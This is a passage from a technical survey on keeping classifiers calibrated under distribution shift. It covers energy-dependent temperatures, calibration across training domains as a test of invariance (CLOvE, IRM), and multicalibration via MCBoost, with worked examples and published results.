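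An accurate network makes few errors on source data, and most of them are on borderline cases, so source data provides few examples of errors on strange inputs. Kim and Kwon therefore add semantic out-of-distribution data, such as images of house numbers or textures, whose correct classes are not among the network's options. Every prediction on these images counts as an error, so nobody has to label them individually.

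These images can also help when fitting a single temperature for all inputs. For example, if a model has 95% accuracy and a margin of 4 on 5,000 source images, adding 100 texture photographs with the same margin, all counted as errors, raises the fitted temperature from 1.36 to 1.53. This may be why Roschewitz and colleagues found such photographs useful even with a single temperature. But adding 1,000 of them raises it to 3.00, which makes the model 16 points underconfident on source images. The number of added images therefore determines how much the model's confidence is lowered, and the source data can't be used to find the right number for a future shift.

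A temperature that depends on energy can limit this side effect by being high only where energies resemble those of errors. Suppose negative energies centre on 12 for correct predictions and 7 for wrong ones, both with a standard deviation of 2, and that T₀ = 1.4, θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 5. The temperature is then 1.24 at a negative energy of 12 and 2.39 at 7. At a negative energy of 1, however, both densities are almost zero and the temperature falls back to 1.41, so an input stranger than anything in the calibration data gets roughly the ordinary source temperature.

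The method also assumes that shifted images of known classes behave like unrelated images. Foggy photographs of dogs may have the same energy as photographs of gravel, but the classifier could be right on 75% of the dogs and is always wrong on the gravel. Training on the texture photographs lowers confidence, but those photographs contain no information about how often the classifier will be right on the dogs.

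On clean and corrupted images together, the energy method had a lower average ECE than ordinary temperature scaling for all ten networks in the main comparison. For DenseNet201, the ECE fell from 9.3% to 4.5% on CIFAR-10, from 11.2% to 5.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 5.5% to 4.9% on ImageNet. Kim and Kwon also compared it with DAC on corrupted images. They combined DAC with ensemble temperature scaling (ETS), which mixes temperature-scaled probabilities with uncorrected and uniform ones. The ECEs are in percent:

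| Dataset and network | ETS | ETS with DAC | Energy | Energy with DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 12.3 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 22.2 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet201 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

Energy alone was about as good as DAC on two datasets and better on the third, and combining the two helped on only one dataset. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main comparison, where ETS had an ECE of 12.0% for the same CIFAR-100 network. That average included clean images, but excluding them could raise it to at most 14.4%. Only the energy method also had the unrelated images to learn from, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data rather than from energy.

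## Calibration in every training domain as a test of invariance

A temperature that depends on the domain or the input leaves the classifier itself unchanged. If the classifier relies on a feature that means one thing in one hospital and something else in the next, the correction has to follow every such change. An alternative is to find a classifier that ignores these features, so that the same probabilities are right in every domain. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, argue that calibration is a way to recognize such a classifier. Their argument has five steps:

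1. Stable features have the same relation to the label in every domain.
2. Spurious features have a relation to the label that changes between domains, including between the training domains.
3. A classifier that uses a spurious feature is therefore miscalibrated in at least one training domain.
4. A classifier that is calibrated in all of them must use only stable features.
5. It will then be calibrated on the target too.

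In Wald and colleagues' example of lung cancer, smoking causes the disease, the disease causes certain signs on a chest X-ray, and both relations hold in any hospital. Marks that technicians put on the X-rays may be correlated with cancer in one hospital but not in another. Wald and colleagues assume that there are no hidden variables and that the hospital has no direct effect on the label. The method needs no inputs from the target domain, but it needs labelled data from several domains and a record of which domain each example came from.

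### A feature that reverses

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) studies a simplified, two-feature version of the Colored MNIST test, in which the task is to tell low digits from high ones. The digit's shape indicates the right class 75% of the time in every domain. Its colour indicates the right class 90% of the time in the first training domain, 80% in the second and only 10% in the target. The two classes are equally common, and the errors of the two features are independent.

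When both features point to class 1, its true rate in the first domain is

(0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.96.

The other rates follow in the same way:

| Features pointing to class 1 | First domain | Second domain | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Shape but not colour | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Shape, ignoring colour | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the pooled data gives class 1 a probability of 0.94 in the first row and 0.35 in the second. It always predicts the class that the colour indicates, so its accuracy is 90% and 80% in the training domains and 10% in the target. Its ECE is zero on the pooled training data, about 0.04 in each training domain and 0.64 in the target. The error of 0.04 is the only sign of the problem in the training data, and it is visible only when ECE is measured separately in each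 domain.

### From invariance to calibration

Let f(X) be the probability that a two-class model gives to class 1. Wald and colleagues call f an invariant classifier if, for every score s and any two training domains d and d′ in which that score occurs,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s, domain d) = P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s, domain d′).

In other words, the calibration curve is the same in every training domain. Dong, Jiang and Yang studied this property between source and target, but here all the domains have labels, so one can check it.

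An invariant classifier need not be calibrated, because it could be wrong in the same way in every domain. The paper's first lemma is that if f is invariant, some function g makes g(f(X)) calibrated in every training domain, with a mean squared error no higher than that of f in any of them. Conversely, any classifier that is calibrated in every training domain is invariant.

To prove the first part, let g(s) be the true rate of class 1 among inputs with score s. Invariance means that g is the same in every domain. Among inputs with g(f(X)) = r, every original score has a true rate of r, so the new score g(f(X)) is calibrated. The squared error cannot rise, because the mean of a set of labels is the constant prediction with the lowest squared error. For the converse, if f is calibrated in both d and d′, both sides of the definition of invariance equal s.

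With only two features, we can list every classifier that is calibrated in both training domains. A classifier groups the four possible inputs by score. No input can be alone in a group, because each one has a different true rate in the two domains, so the groups must be either all four inputs together or two pairs. Pairing by colour fails because the rates differ between the domains (0.9 and 0.8). Pairing by whether the features agree gives a rate of 0.5 in both pairs, which is the same as having one group. The only calibrated classifiers are therefore the one that uses shape alone and the one that always gives 0.5.

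### The link to invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, starts from a representation Φ(X) of the input. It looks for a representation on which the same final classifier w is the best possible one in every training domain. If R_d is the average loss in domain d, the problem is to

minimize Σ_d R_d(w ∘ Φ), where w minimizes R_d(w ∘ Φ) in every training domain d.

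For squared or logistic loss, the average label at Φ(X) = z in domain d determines the best prediction there. As Kamath and colleagues show, a shared w can therefore exist only if these averages agree across domains. If we take the classifier's score as the representation, this condition is the definition of an invariant classifier. In its ideal form, IRM therefore requires the same thing as multi-domain calibration, up to the function g.

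The ideal form is very hard to optimize, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one, IRMv1. IRMv1 multiplies the classifier's output by a number w and penalizes the squared slope of each domain's loss at w = 1. When the output is a logit and the loss is NLL, w is the inverse of a temperature. The penalty is then zero exactly when the best temperature in every training domain is 1. Like any temperature fit, this matches only one average per domain, but calibration has to hold at every score.

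The difference matters in an example from Kamath and colleagues. The stable feature is right 90% of the time, while the spurious one is right 80% of the time in one training domain, 75% in the other, and 10% in the target. The table gives each solution's probability of class 1 under squared loss and the resulting target ECE. The last row uses the exact version of the condition that IRMv1 approximates.

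| Method | Both features point to class 1 | Only the stable one does | Target ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Scaling condition only | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.37 |

All three classifiers predict the class that the stable feature indicates, so they are all 90% accurate in every domain and differ only in calibration. In the two training domains, the true rates are 0.97 and 0.96 when the features agree, so a score of 0.98 is too high. The true rates are 0.69 and 0.75 when the features disagree, so a score of 0.65 is too low. These errors cancel in the average used in the scaling condition. Penalizing calibration error at each score would rule out this solution.

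### When calibration removes every spurious feature

Wald and colleagues also prove a theorem for a linear model with d spurious features, since real classifiers have far more than two features. Class 1 makes up the same fraction of examples in every domain. The stable features follow a normal distribution with mean μ for class 1 and −μ for class 0, and their covariance matrix Σ is the same for both classes and all domains. In domain i, the spurious features have means μᵢ and −μᵢ and covariance Σᵢ. The classifier takes a weighted sum of all the features and turns it into a probability with an invertible function such as σ.

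The theorem needs k > 2d training domains in general position, which means that for every non-zero vector v, the k vectors

(Σᵢv + μᵢ, 1)

span all d + 1 dimensions. Any linear classifier that is calibrated in all k domains then gives every spurious feature a weight of zero. It is also calibrated in every other domain of this form, including those where the spurious features reverse.

Here is the core of the proof. Let a and b be the weights on the stable and spurious features. In domain i, the weighted sum has mean mᵢ for class 1 and −mᵢ for class 0, with variance vᵢ, where

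mᵢ = a·μ + b·μᵢ and vᵢ = aᵀΣa + bᵀΣᵢb.

By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of class 1 when the sum equals s are 2s·mᵢ/vᵢ plus a constant. Calibration requires the same log-odds in every domain, so mᵢ/vᵢ must be the same in all of them. Unless the classifier is constant, we can rescale the weights to make this ratio 1. Setting mᵢ = vᵢ and rearranging gives

b·(Σᵢb − μᵢ) = c, where c = a·μ − aᵀΣa.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on i, so the vector (b, −c) is perpendicular to (Σᵢb − μᵢ, 1) for every i. If b were not zero, these vectors would span the whole space by general position. Only the zero vector is perpendicular to the whole space, so b = 0.

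The number of training domains matters even with one spurious feature. Suppose the stable feature has variance 1 and a mean of 1 for class 1 and −1 for class 0. The spurious feature has the same means and variance in the first domain, but means of ±3 and variance 3 in the second. If the classes are equally common, a classifier whose log-odds are twice the sum of the two features is perfectly calibrated in both domains. In a third domain, where the spurious feature's means are reversed to −1 for class 1 and 1 for class 0, the sum has mean zero for both classes. Every prediction is right only half the time, whatever its confidence. Including the third domain in training would have revealed this miscalibration.

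Sets of domains that are not in general position have measure zero among all possible sets, but sets close to them are not so rare. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), which studies a similar linear model, notes that domains can differ a lot overall while hardly changing some spurious directions. Such directions would be hard to detect with limited data.

The theorem also requires more domains than most people have. A network with 500 spurious features in its last layer would need more than 1,000 domains. If the spurious features in each domain are uncorrelated and have equal variance, d + 2 suitably varied domains are enough for d spurious features, but that is still 502. Wald and colleagues describe their theory as motivation for using multi-domain calibration in practice rather than a full justification.

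### Three ways to use it

The simplest method selects among existing models. It recalibrates each candidate with isotonic regression, measures its ECE on held-out data from each training domain, and discards any candidate whose accuracy on those domains is below a chosen threshold. It then keeps the remaining model with the lowest average ECE. Recalibrating first is essential because an invariant model can start out badly calibrated.

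A second method, robust isotonic regression, corrects the scores of one trained model. Instead of fitting a non-decreasing function z to the pooled data, as ordinary isotonic regression would, it picks the z with the lowest squared error in the worst domain:

minimize over z: max_d (1/n_d) Σᵢ (z(f(xᵢ)) − yᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the n_d validation examples from domain d.

Wald and colleagues intend the robust fit, which minimizes the largest squared error across domains, to limit the worst calibration error in any domain. It can instead increase that error, because squared error also depends on how hard a domain's outcomes are to predict. Suppose every patient gets the same score, and the true rate is 0.9 in one hospital and 0.6 in another of equal size. The pooled fit gives 0.75, which is off by 15 percentage points in each. The robust fit gives 0.6, which is off by 30 points in the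 first hospital. It settles there because the second hospital's outcomes are harder to predict, so its squared error is the larger of the two even at 0.6.

The third method is a training penalty called CLOvE, short for calibration loss over environments. It builds on maximum mean calibration error, a measure that Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain introduced in 2018 and that doesn't need bins. Let rᵢ be the confidence on example i, and let cᵢ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. For n examples from one domain, the error is

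M = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢ − rᵢ)(cⱼ − rⱼ) · exp(−2.5(rᵢ − rⱼ)²).

The exponential is 1 when two confidences are equal and shrinks as they move apart. If ten predictions all have a confidence of 0.8 and eight are right, the terms cancel and M = 0. If only six are right, M = 0.04, the square of the 20-point gap. CLOvE adds these errors over the training domains and minimizes

Σ_d [L_d + λM_d],

where L_d is the ordinary loss in domain d and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With unlimited data, the penalty is zero exactly when the classifier has top-label calibration in every training domain.

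However, the exponential shrinks slowly, and is still 0.80 between confidences of 0.6 and 0.9. If half the predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and are overconfident by 20 points, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and are underconfident by 20 points, M is only 0.004, compared with 0.036 if both halves were overconfident by 20 points. Unless λ is large, CLOvE mostly controls a domain's average overconfidence.

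### Results on Colored MNIST

Wald and colleagues trained 100 networks with each of three methods (ordinary training, IRMv1 and CLOvE), varying the training settings. Average ECE on held-out data from the training domains correlated with accuracy on the target at −0.92, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty.

In the first example, with its 75%, 90% and 80% domains, selecting the model with the highest training-domain accuracy gave 85% accuracy on those domains and 11% on the target. Selecting by average ECE, with an accuracy threshold just below 75%, raised target accuracy to 65%, compared with 75% for the best invariant classifier. The threshold has to be below 75% because a higher one would leave only models that use colour. On real data, the accuracy of the best invariant classifier is unknown, so it can't be used to set the threshold.

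As a training method, CLOvE was no better than IRMv1 in these domains. Both produced some nearly invariant networks, and IRMv1 produced more, though Wald and colleagues did not tune the range of settings for CLOvE. They also built a version of the scaling failure, in which colour was the stable feature. In this version, most CLOvE networks came close to the invariant solution, while the IRMv1 network with the lowest training objective ended near the flawed one.

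### Results on WILDS

WILDS is a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in practice. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in tissue images, and the test images come from a new hospital. In FMoW, the task is to classify land use in satellite images, and the test images come from later years. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and the domains are the demographic groups that the comments mention. DeepCORAL is a training method that matches the means and covariances of features across domains. The table gives test accuracy in percent, which for FMoW is the accuracy in the worst region.

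| Dataset and training | No correction | Pooled isotonic | Robust isotonic | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, ordinary | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| FMoW, IRM | 31.3 | 31.8 | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| Camelyon17, ordinary | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| Camelyon17, DeepCORAL | 72.4 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.0 |
| Camelyon17, IRM | 70.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| CivilComments, ordinary | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |
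| CivilComments, IRM | 40.6 | 69.0 | 68.9 | 68.5 |

These large gains are weak evidence for the theory. With two classes, a non-decreasing correction can't change the order of the scores, so it affects accuracy only by moving the threshold between the classes. The gains in the isotonic columns for Camelyon17 and CivilComments therefore come from a better threshold, not from ignoring spurious features. Most of the gain on CivilComments comes from the pooled version, which doesn't use the domains.

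CLOvE can change the order because it trains a small new network on the original network's features, using labelled validation data that the original had not trained on. The comparison doesn't include the same small network trained on the same data without the penalty, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from the penalty and how much from retraining. Wald and colleagues also changed the standard data splits so that validation data came from several domains. In Camelyon17, they trained on four hospitals, while the benchmark uses three for training and a fourth for validation, so their figures are hard to compare with other published results.

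The results on Camelyon17 are noisy too. Over four runs of ordinary training, accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points before correction and 4.9 with CLOvE. The lower variance may be as useful as the higher average accuracy.

The larger gap is that Wald and colleagues measured calibration on the training domains, but their main tables report accuracy rather than calibration error for the target. A model with higher accuracy or a better threshold can still be badly overconfident there.

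### Where the argument can fail

As the two-feature example showed, a constant predictor passes the test whenever the class proportions are the same in every domain, so the selection method needs an accuracy threshold and CLOvE needs the ordinary loss. Neither safeguard protects against the intermediate case, where a model drops some useful stable features because this makes calibration easier.

Spurious correlations also have to vary in strength across the training domains. If colour had predicted the label correctly 90% of the time in both training domains, the classifier that relies on it would have been perfectly calibrated in both, but on the target its confidence would have averaged 81% and its accuracy 10%. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, treats this variation as crucial and deliberately gives each training set a spurious correlation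 of a different strength. A hospital, however, has to rely on the variation already in its data.

This test assumes that the label rule is the same in every domain, and a change in prevalence alone violates that assumption. If two training hospitals differ only in prevalence, as in the earlier X-ray example, a shadow can mean a 25% chance of disease in one and a 67% chance in the other. No classifier that uses only the shadow can be calibrated in both hospitals, not even a constant predictor, although the shadow is a completely stable sign of the disease. Multi-domain calibration becomes possible only if the classifier also uses information about what makes the disease more common, such as patients' ages. Otherwise, it is better to correct for prevalence directly.

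Using only stable features doesn't guarantee calibration either, so the last step of the argument can fail even when the earlier steps hold. The earlier classifier that gave two groups of patients the same score of 0.8 uses no spurious features. It is calibrated in every training hospital where the groups are equally common, but not in a target hospital where their mix differs. Wald and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the stable features have the same distribution within each class in every domain. Without such an assumption, multi-domain calibration guarantees calibration only on mixtures of the training domains, because the true rate at each score is then an average of rates that all equal the score.

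The theorems also assume unlimited data. Kamath and colleagues point out that a predictor that is invariant in the full distributions may not be invariant in finite samples from them. Conversely, a network that classifies every training example correctly with confidence near 1 has a calibration error close to zero in every training domain, whatever features it uses. Calibration across domains therefore has to be measured on held-out examples. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that classifiers that fit their training data perfectly violate invariance even in very simple settings. They also give an algorithm that avoids a perfect fit and finds an invariant classifier in the same setting.

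Even held-out examples cover only the kinds of input that occur in training. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a classifier that matches the ideal invariant one on nearly all the training data and behaves like an ordinary one everywhere else. This classifier's IRM penalty is almost zero. If the spurious features in the target are far from their training values, nearly all target inputs fall in the region where the classifier relies on those features. An average calibration error would miss this too because, like the penalty, it gives almost no weight to regions where the training domains have almost no data.

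### Evidence on target calibration

*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) did measure calibration on the target. On Colored MNIST, ordinary training gave much worse calibration on the target than on the training domains. IRMv1 and several variants had similar calibration errors on both, and a stronger IRMv1 penalty improved calibration on the target.

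The benefit was less consistent on datasets where no correlation reverses. This table gives the variance of ECE, with ECE measured in percent, across the training and test domains of three such datasets. Rotated MNIST has digits at different angles, PACS has images in four styles, and VLCS combines four photograph collections. IB-IRM adds a penalty on the variance of the features, and IRM Game trains a separate classifier for each domain and averages them.

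| Method | Rotated MNIST | PACS | VLCS | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.2 | 19.9 | 18.0 | 77.4% |
| IRMv1 | 3.6 | 23.6 | 66.0 | 78.1% |
| IB-IRM | 0.2 | 22.1 | 5.8 | 76.8% |
| IRM Game | 4.4 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 76.7% |

IRMv1 made calibration less even across domains than ordinary training did on all three datasets. Yoshida and Naganuma favour IB-IRM, which did very well on two of the datasets but not on PACS. They also report a trade-off between accuracy and calibration on the target domain.

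Their measure can miss differences between domains, because domains can have equal ECE but different calibration curves. The colour-based classifier from the two-feature example has an ECE of 0.04 in both training domains, so the variance is zero, even though the classifier is underconfident in one and overconfident in the other. Yoshida and Naganuma rule out this case by assuming that models are overconfident in every domain. Including the target domain's ECE in the variance would also reveal the problem, but that requires target labels.

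Gong and colleagues provide limited but more direct evidence. They created ten domains from different maps in the video game StarCraft II, using four for training, four for calibration and two as targets. Their calibration algorithms lowered the target ECE further when they also trained the network to produce features that don't depend on the domain. This supports combining invariance with calibration, but they did not use calibration to find the invariant features.

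In the largest independent test, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned over 31,000 image classifiers and evaluated them on 172 pairs of source and target datasets. They found that good calibration on several domains did not reliably go with high accuracy on another. The relation was favourable on Office-Home but unfavourable on DomainNet. They trained each network on one dataset and measured its calibration on others, so this tests calibration as a way to choose models, not CLOvE as a way to train them.

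The results from Wenzel and colleagues are more encouraging for predicting calibration. Of the measures they examined, calibration transferred worst from source to target. Calibration on other held-out domains predicted target calibration much better than source calibration did, and better than calibration on artificially corrupted source images. Average ECE across domains may therefore be more useful for choosing a well-calibrated model than for choosing an accurate one. Wald and colleagues emphasized the latter use.

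Later work has also extended the idea. *Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning* (2023) treats CLOvE as one of several penalties that balance a model across domains, alongside IRM and a penalty on differences in loss. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) starts from multicalibration, which requires calibration on many subgroups at once, and lets the groups depend on the label as well as the input. This allows the relation between inputs and labels to change, but the paper's algorithm is for regression, not classification.

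## Calibration over many subgroups as protection against unknown shifts

Checking calibration in every training domain requires a record of which domain each example came from, and many datasets contain only one domain. Multicalibration needs a single labelled dataset and requires calibration on a very large number of overlapping subgroups within it, such as smokers or patients over 65. If the target differs from the source only in how common these subgroups are, the probabilities stay calibrated, even if nobody knew in advance which subgroups would grow.

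### From named groups to a class of groups

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a fairness requirement. In one example, a lender predicts the same low chance of repayment for everyone in a poor community. If that prediction matches the community's average repayment rate, it is calibrated for the community but too low for members who are likely to repay. Checking calibration for a few named groups can't detect this. Multicalibration therefore requires calibration for every sufficiently large group defined by a simple rule, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree.

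Take two classes, with Y = 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and let f(X) be the predicted probability of the first. Let C be a collection of functions of the input. The classifier is multicalibrated over C if, for every function c in C and every score s,

E_p[c(X)(Y − f(X)) | f(X) = s] = 0.

When c is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, this is ordinary calibration within the group. Other choices of c give some inputs more weight than others. For top-label calibration with more than two classes, Y can indicate whether the predicted class is correct, with f(X) as the confidence.

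Multi-domain calibration, the goal of CLOvE, can be impossible when the label rule differs between domains. Multicalibration avoids this problem because the groups in C depend only on the input, so predicting the true label probability for each input always satisfies it, however large C is.

### One predictor for many targets

Suppose covariate shift holds and the source covers the target, so the importance weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is finite. Applying the importance-weighting identity within a single score level gives

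q(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) − s = E_p[w(X)(Y − f(X)) | f(X) = s] / E_p[w(X) | f(X) = s].

If w is in C, the numerator is zero at every score, so the same classifier is calibrated on every target whose weight is in C. The condition also holds for sums and multiples of the functions in C, so if C contains a list of groups, the classifier is calibrated on every target that changes only the sizes of those groups. In the earlier example of two patient groups that share a score of 0.8, including both groups in C would require separate scores of 0.9 and 0.7, which are correct for any mix of the two groups.

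Ordinary importance weighting estimates w from target inputs and has to re-estimate it for each new target. Calibrating over many subgroups doesn't require estimating w, but C has to contain w or a close approximation to it.

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, proved a version of this result for a weaker condition, often called multiaccuracy, which drops the score level:

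|E_p[c(X)(Y − f(X))]| ≤ α for every c in C.

If C contains a function ŵ that approximates w, then

|E_q[Y − f(X)]| ≤ α + E_p|w(X) − ŵ(X)|.

The average prediction on the target is therefore close to the true share of class 1. This guarantee is weaker than calibration because errors in individual scores can cancel out in the average. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the idea from averages to prediction and uncertainty estimates, and *Multi-CATE* (2024) applies it to estimates of how much a treatment helps different patients.

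### Finding and repairing a violated group

The usual algorithm, MCBoost, starts from any trained model. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, describe a general version:

1. Sort the labelled examples into bins by their current score.
2. In each bin, fit a simple model, such as a linear regression or a small tree, to the remaining errors Y − f(X).
3. On validation data, find the fitted function h with the largest average product of h(X) and the error.
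4. If that violation, divided by the typical size of h, is below a tolerance α, stop.
5. Otherwise, move the scores in the direction of h and repeat.

Here is one step for 1,000 patients who all have a score of 0.30. The three functions in C pick out all patients, patients over 65, and smokers.

| Patients | Number | Share with the disease | Score before | Score after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
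| Younger non-smokers | 400 | 15% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Younger smokers | 300 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Older non-smokers | 200 | 45% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Older smokers | 100 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Overall, 300 patients have the disease, so the score is calibrated across all patients and the violation is zero. Among the 300 older patients, the disease rate is 50%, so the violation is 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06. Among the 400 smokers, the rate is 37.5%, so the violation is 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.03. The algorithm picks the older patients because their violation is largest, and raises their score by 0.20.

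This breaks calibration at 0.30, because only 21% of the patients who still have that score are ill. The next round lowers their score to 0.21. If 60% of a new clinic's patients are older and the share of smokers at each age is unchanged, 39% of its patients will be ill. The original model would predict 30% there, while the model after two rounds would predict 39% on average.

The first step also lowers the mean squared error by 0.06²/0.3 = 0.012. With the best step size, the reduction is always the square of the violation in step 4. The squared error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so the algorithm stops after at most 1/α² steps. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching rate for a variant that companies already use at web scale. After T rounds, the multicalibration error on the training data is at most of order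 1/√T. In the paper's experiments, keeping the error low on held-out data required stopping early.

Ye and Li also work out which functions the final model is protected against. In the limit, these are all sums of the functions that the algorithm can add, and anything those sums can approximate. This set is small for the three functions above but huge for small decision trees, because sums of many trees can approximate very complicated functions. The result requires every audit to find a violation whose size is at least some fixed fraction of the worst one's. That can be hard, since Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration is as difficult as finding a rule in C that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance.

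### Evidence from survey data

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two US health surveys linked to death records, with NHANES (20,050 adults) as the source and NHIS (19,738 adults) as the target. They used ten attributes, such as age, income and smoking, to estimate the share of people in the target who died within 15 years. The two surveys sampled different kinds of people, and mortality was 27.7% in the source and 17.6% in the target. They trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on the source and corrected it with MCBoost, using linear regressions to find the violations.

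The main competing method was propensity weighting, the statisticians' term for importance weighting with a model of which survey each person is in. The table gives errors in percentage points, and its middle column averages the absolute errors over 12 groups based on sex, age and ethnicity.

| Method | Whole target | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source average | 10.1 | 6.5 | 18.6 |
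| Propensity weighting, one model | 2.4 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Propensity weighting, one model per group | Not given | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Random forest | 1.1 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Random forest trained with propensity weights | 0.4 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Random forest with MCBoost | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

MCBoost improved on the plain random forest in 11 of the 12 groups, all except people aged 75 and over. The corrected forest needed no target data for training or correction and used target inputs only to average its predictions, whereas every propensity method needs target inputs to fit its weights. But among people aged 18 to 24, the corrected forest predicted mortality of 4.0% when the truth was 2.2%. That error is only 1.8 percentage points, but it is large relative to the true rate and slightly larger than the error from using the source average for that group.

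These are errors in group averages, so the experiment tests multiaccuracy. A model could do equally well on this test and still give too many scores near 0 and 1.

### When the class misses the shift

Kim and colleagues' second experiment shows how much the choice of C matters. They used 31,319 online interviews as the source data to estimate how many people had voted in the 2014 US midterm election. They modelled the difference between these interviews and higher-quality surveys, then exaggerated it to create extreme targets. When they used linear regressions to find violations, the corrected model had low error overall, competitive with propensity weighting. When they used decision trees, it did well on shifts that followed a decision tree but had considerable error on shifts that followed a logistic curve.

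Checking only simple groups can also miss errors in their combinations. Suppose the four kinds of patient in the example are equally common, and the disease rate is 40% among older smokers and younger non-smokers but 20% among the other two. A score of 0.30 for everyone then matches the average rate among older patients, among smokers and among all patients, so the algorithm stops at once. In a clinic that sees only older smokers, the disease rate is 40%. Adding that combination to C would fix this case, but a user who doesn't know the shift can't be sure which combinations to add.

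The natural response is to make C as rich as possible, but the amount of labelled data limits how rich it can be. Estimating a rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points can take 100 labelled examples. If a group makes up 5% of the data and its scores are spread evenly over ten bins, checking every bin can take 20,000 labelled examples in total. The number of groups is less of a problem, because Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound on the sample size grows only with the logarithm of that number.

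Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that one can make any model multicalibrated without making it less accurate, which agrees with the argument about squared error above. In Ye and Li's simulations, however, using more groups and finer bins improved calibration but could slightly increase the prediction error. Finite data also explains this difference, because with many small cells, some of the violations that the algorithm repairs are noise. Ye and Li found that cross-validation was a robust way to decide when to stop the algorithm.

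No choice of C helps with inputs that the source lacks. If the source has no patients under 18, the model will pass every audit regardless of what it predicts for children, and the weight for a target that includes them is infinite.

### Groups that depend on the label

The remaining assumption is covariate shift. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* relaxes it by letting each function c depend on the label as well as the input. If C contains the ratio q(x, y)/p(x, y) for a target distribution, a multicalibrated model is calibrated on that target even when the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

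The price is that a useful multicalibrated model may no longer exist. In the earlier X-ray example, prevalence rises from 10% to 40% under label shift, so the ratio is 4 for patients with the disease and 2/3 for the others. Among patients with a shadow, 25% of whom have the disease in the source, the weighted condition for a score s is

0.25 × 4 × (1 − s) − 0.75 × (2/3) × s = 0,

which gives s = 0.67. Ordinary source calibration requires s = 0.25, and one score can't be both. The paper proves that any calibrated model has a largest class over which it is multicalibrated, and that this class consists of combinations of the ratios for targets on which the model stays calibrated. Choosing C therefore means deciding which changes in the label rule to allow for, much as choosing training domains does. The paper reports better results than existing methods on estimates of poverty, income and power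 use, but these are regression tasks.

It also proves that multicalibration over a rich enough class gives nearly the best possible squared error on every covariate shift that the class covers. The constants make this guarantee useless in practice. With ten score levels, getting within 0.3 of the best squared error would require a squared multicalibration error below about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, even though always predicting 0.5 gets within 0.25.

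### Deep networks and mixtures of experts

Multicalibration suited the surveys because the attributes that differed between them, such as age and ethnicity, were columns in the data. A linear function of ten columns may come close to the true weight, but a linear function of pixels will not describe a change of scanner. One can instead define groups by a network's internal features, as in work mentioned by Ye and Li that groups language-model answers by clusters of such features to score hallucinations. The argument then holds only if the label has the same relation to those features in source and target, which covariate shift on the raw images does not guarantee. For a shift from photographs to sketches, the source contains almost nothing like the target, so the weight is close to infinite whichever features one uses. Multicalibration is a more plausible protection when known kinds of input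 become more common, such as online comments about one religion.

*Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift* (Wong, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that divide inputs into groups themselves. A mixture of experts contains several smaller predictors and a router that weights their predictions for each input. With hard routing, each input goes to one expert. If every expert is calibrated on the inputs it receives, the whole model stays calibrated when some experts' inputs become more common.

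Soft routing removes this protection because it averages the experts' outputs. Different combinations of router weights and expert outputs can give the same score but have different true rates, like the two patient groups that shared a score of 0.8, so calibration can fail when the proportions of these combinations change. Wong and colleagues prove that calibration holds under every such change only if the score matches the true rate for each combination, and calibrating the experts individually does not ensure this.

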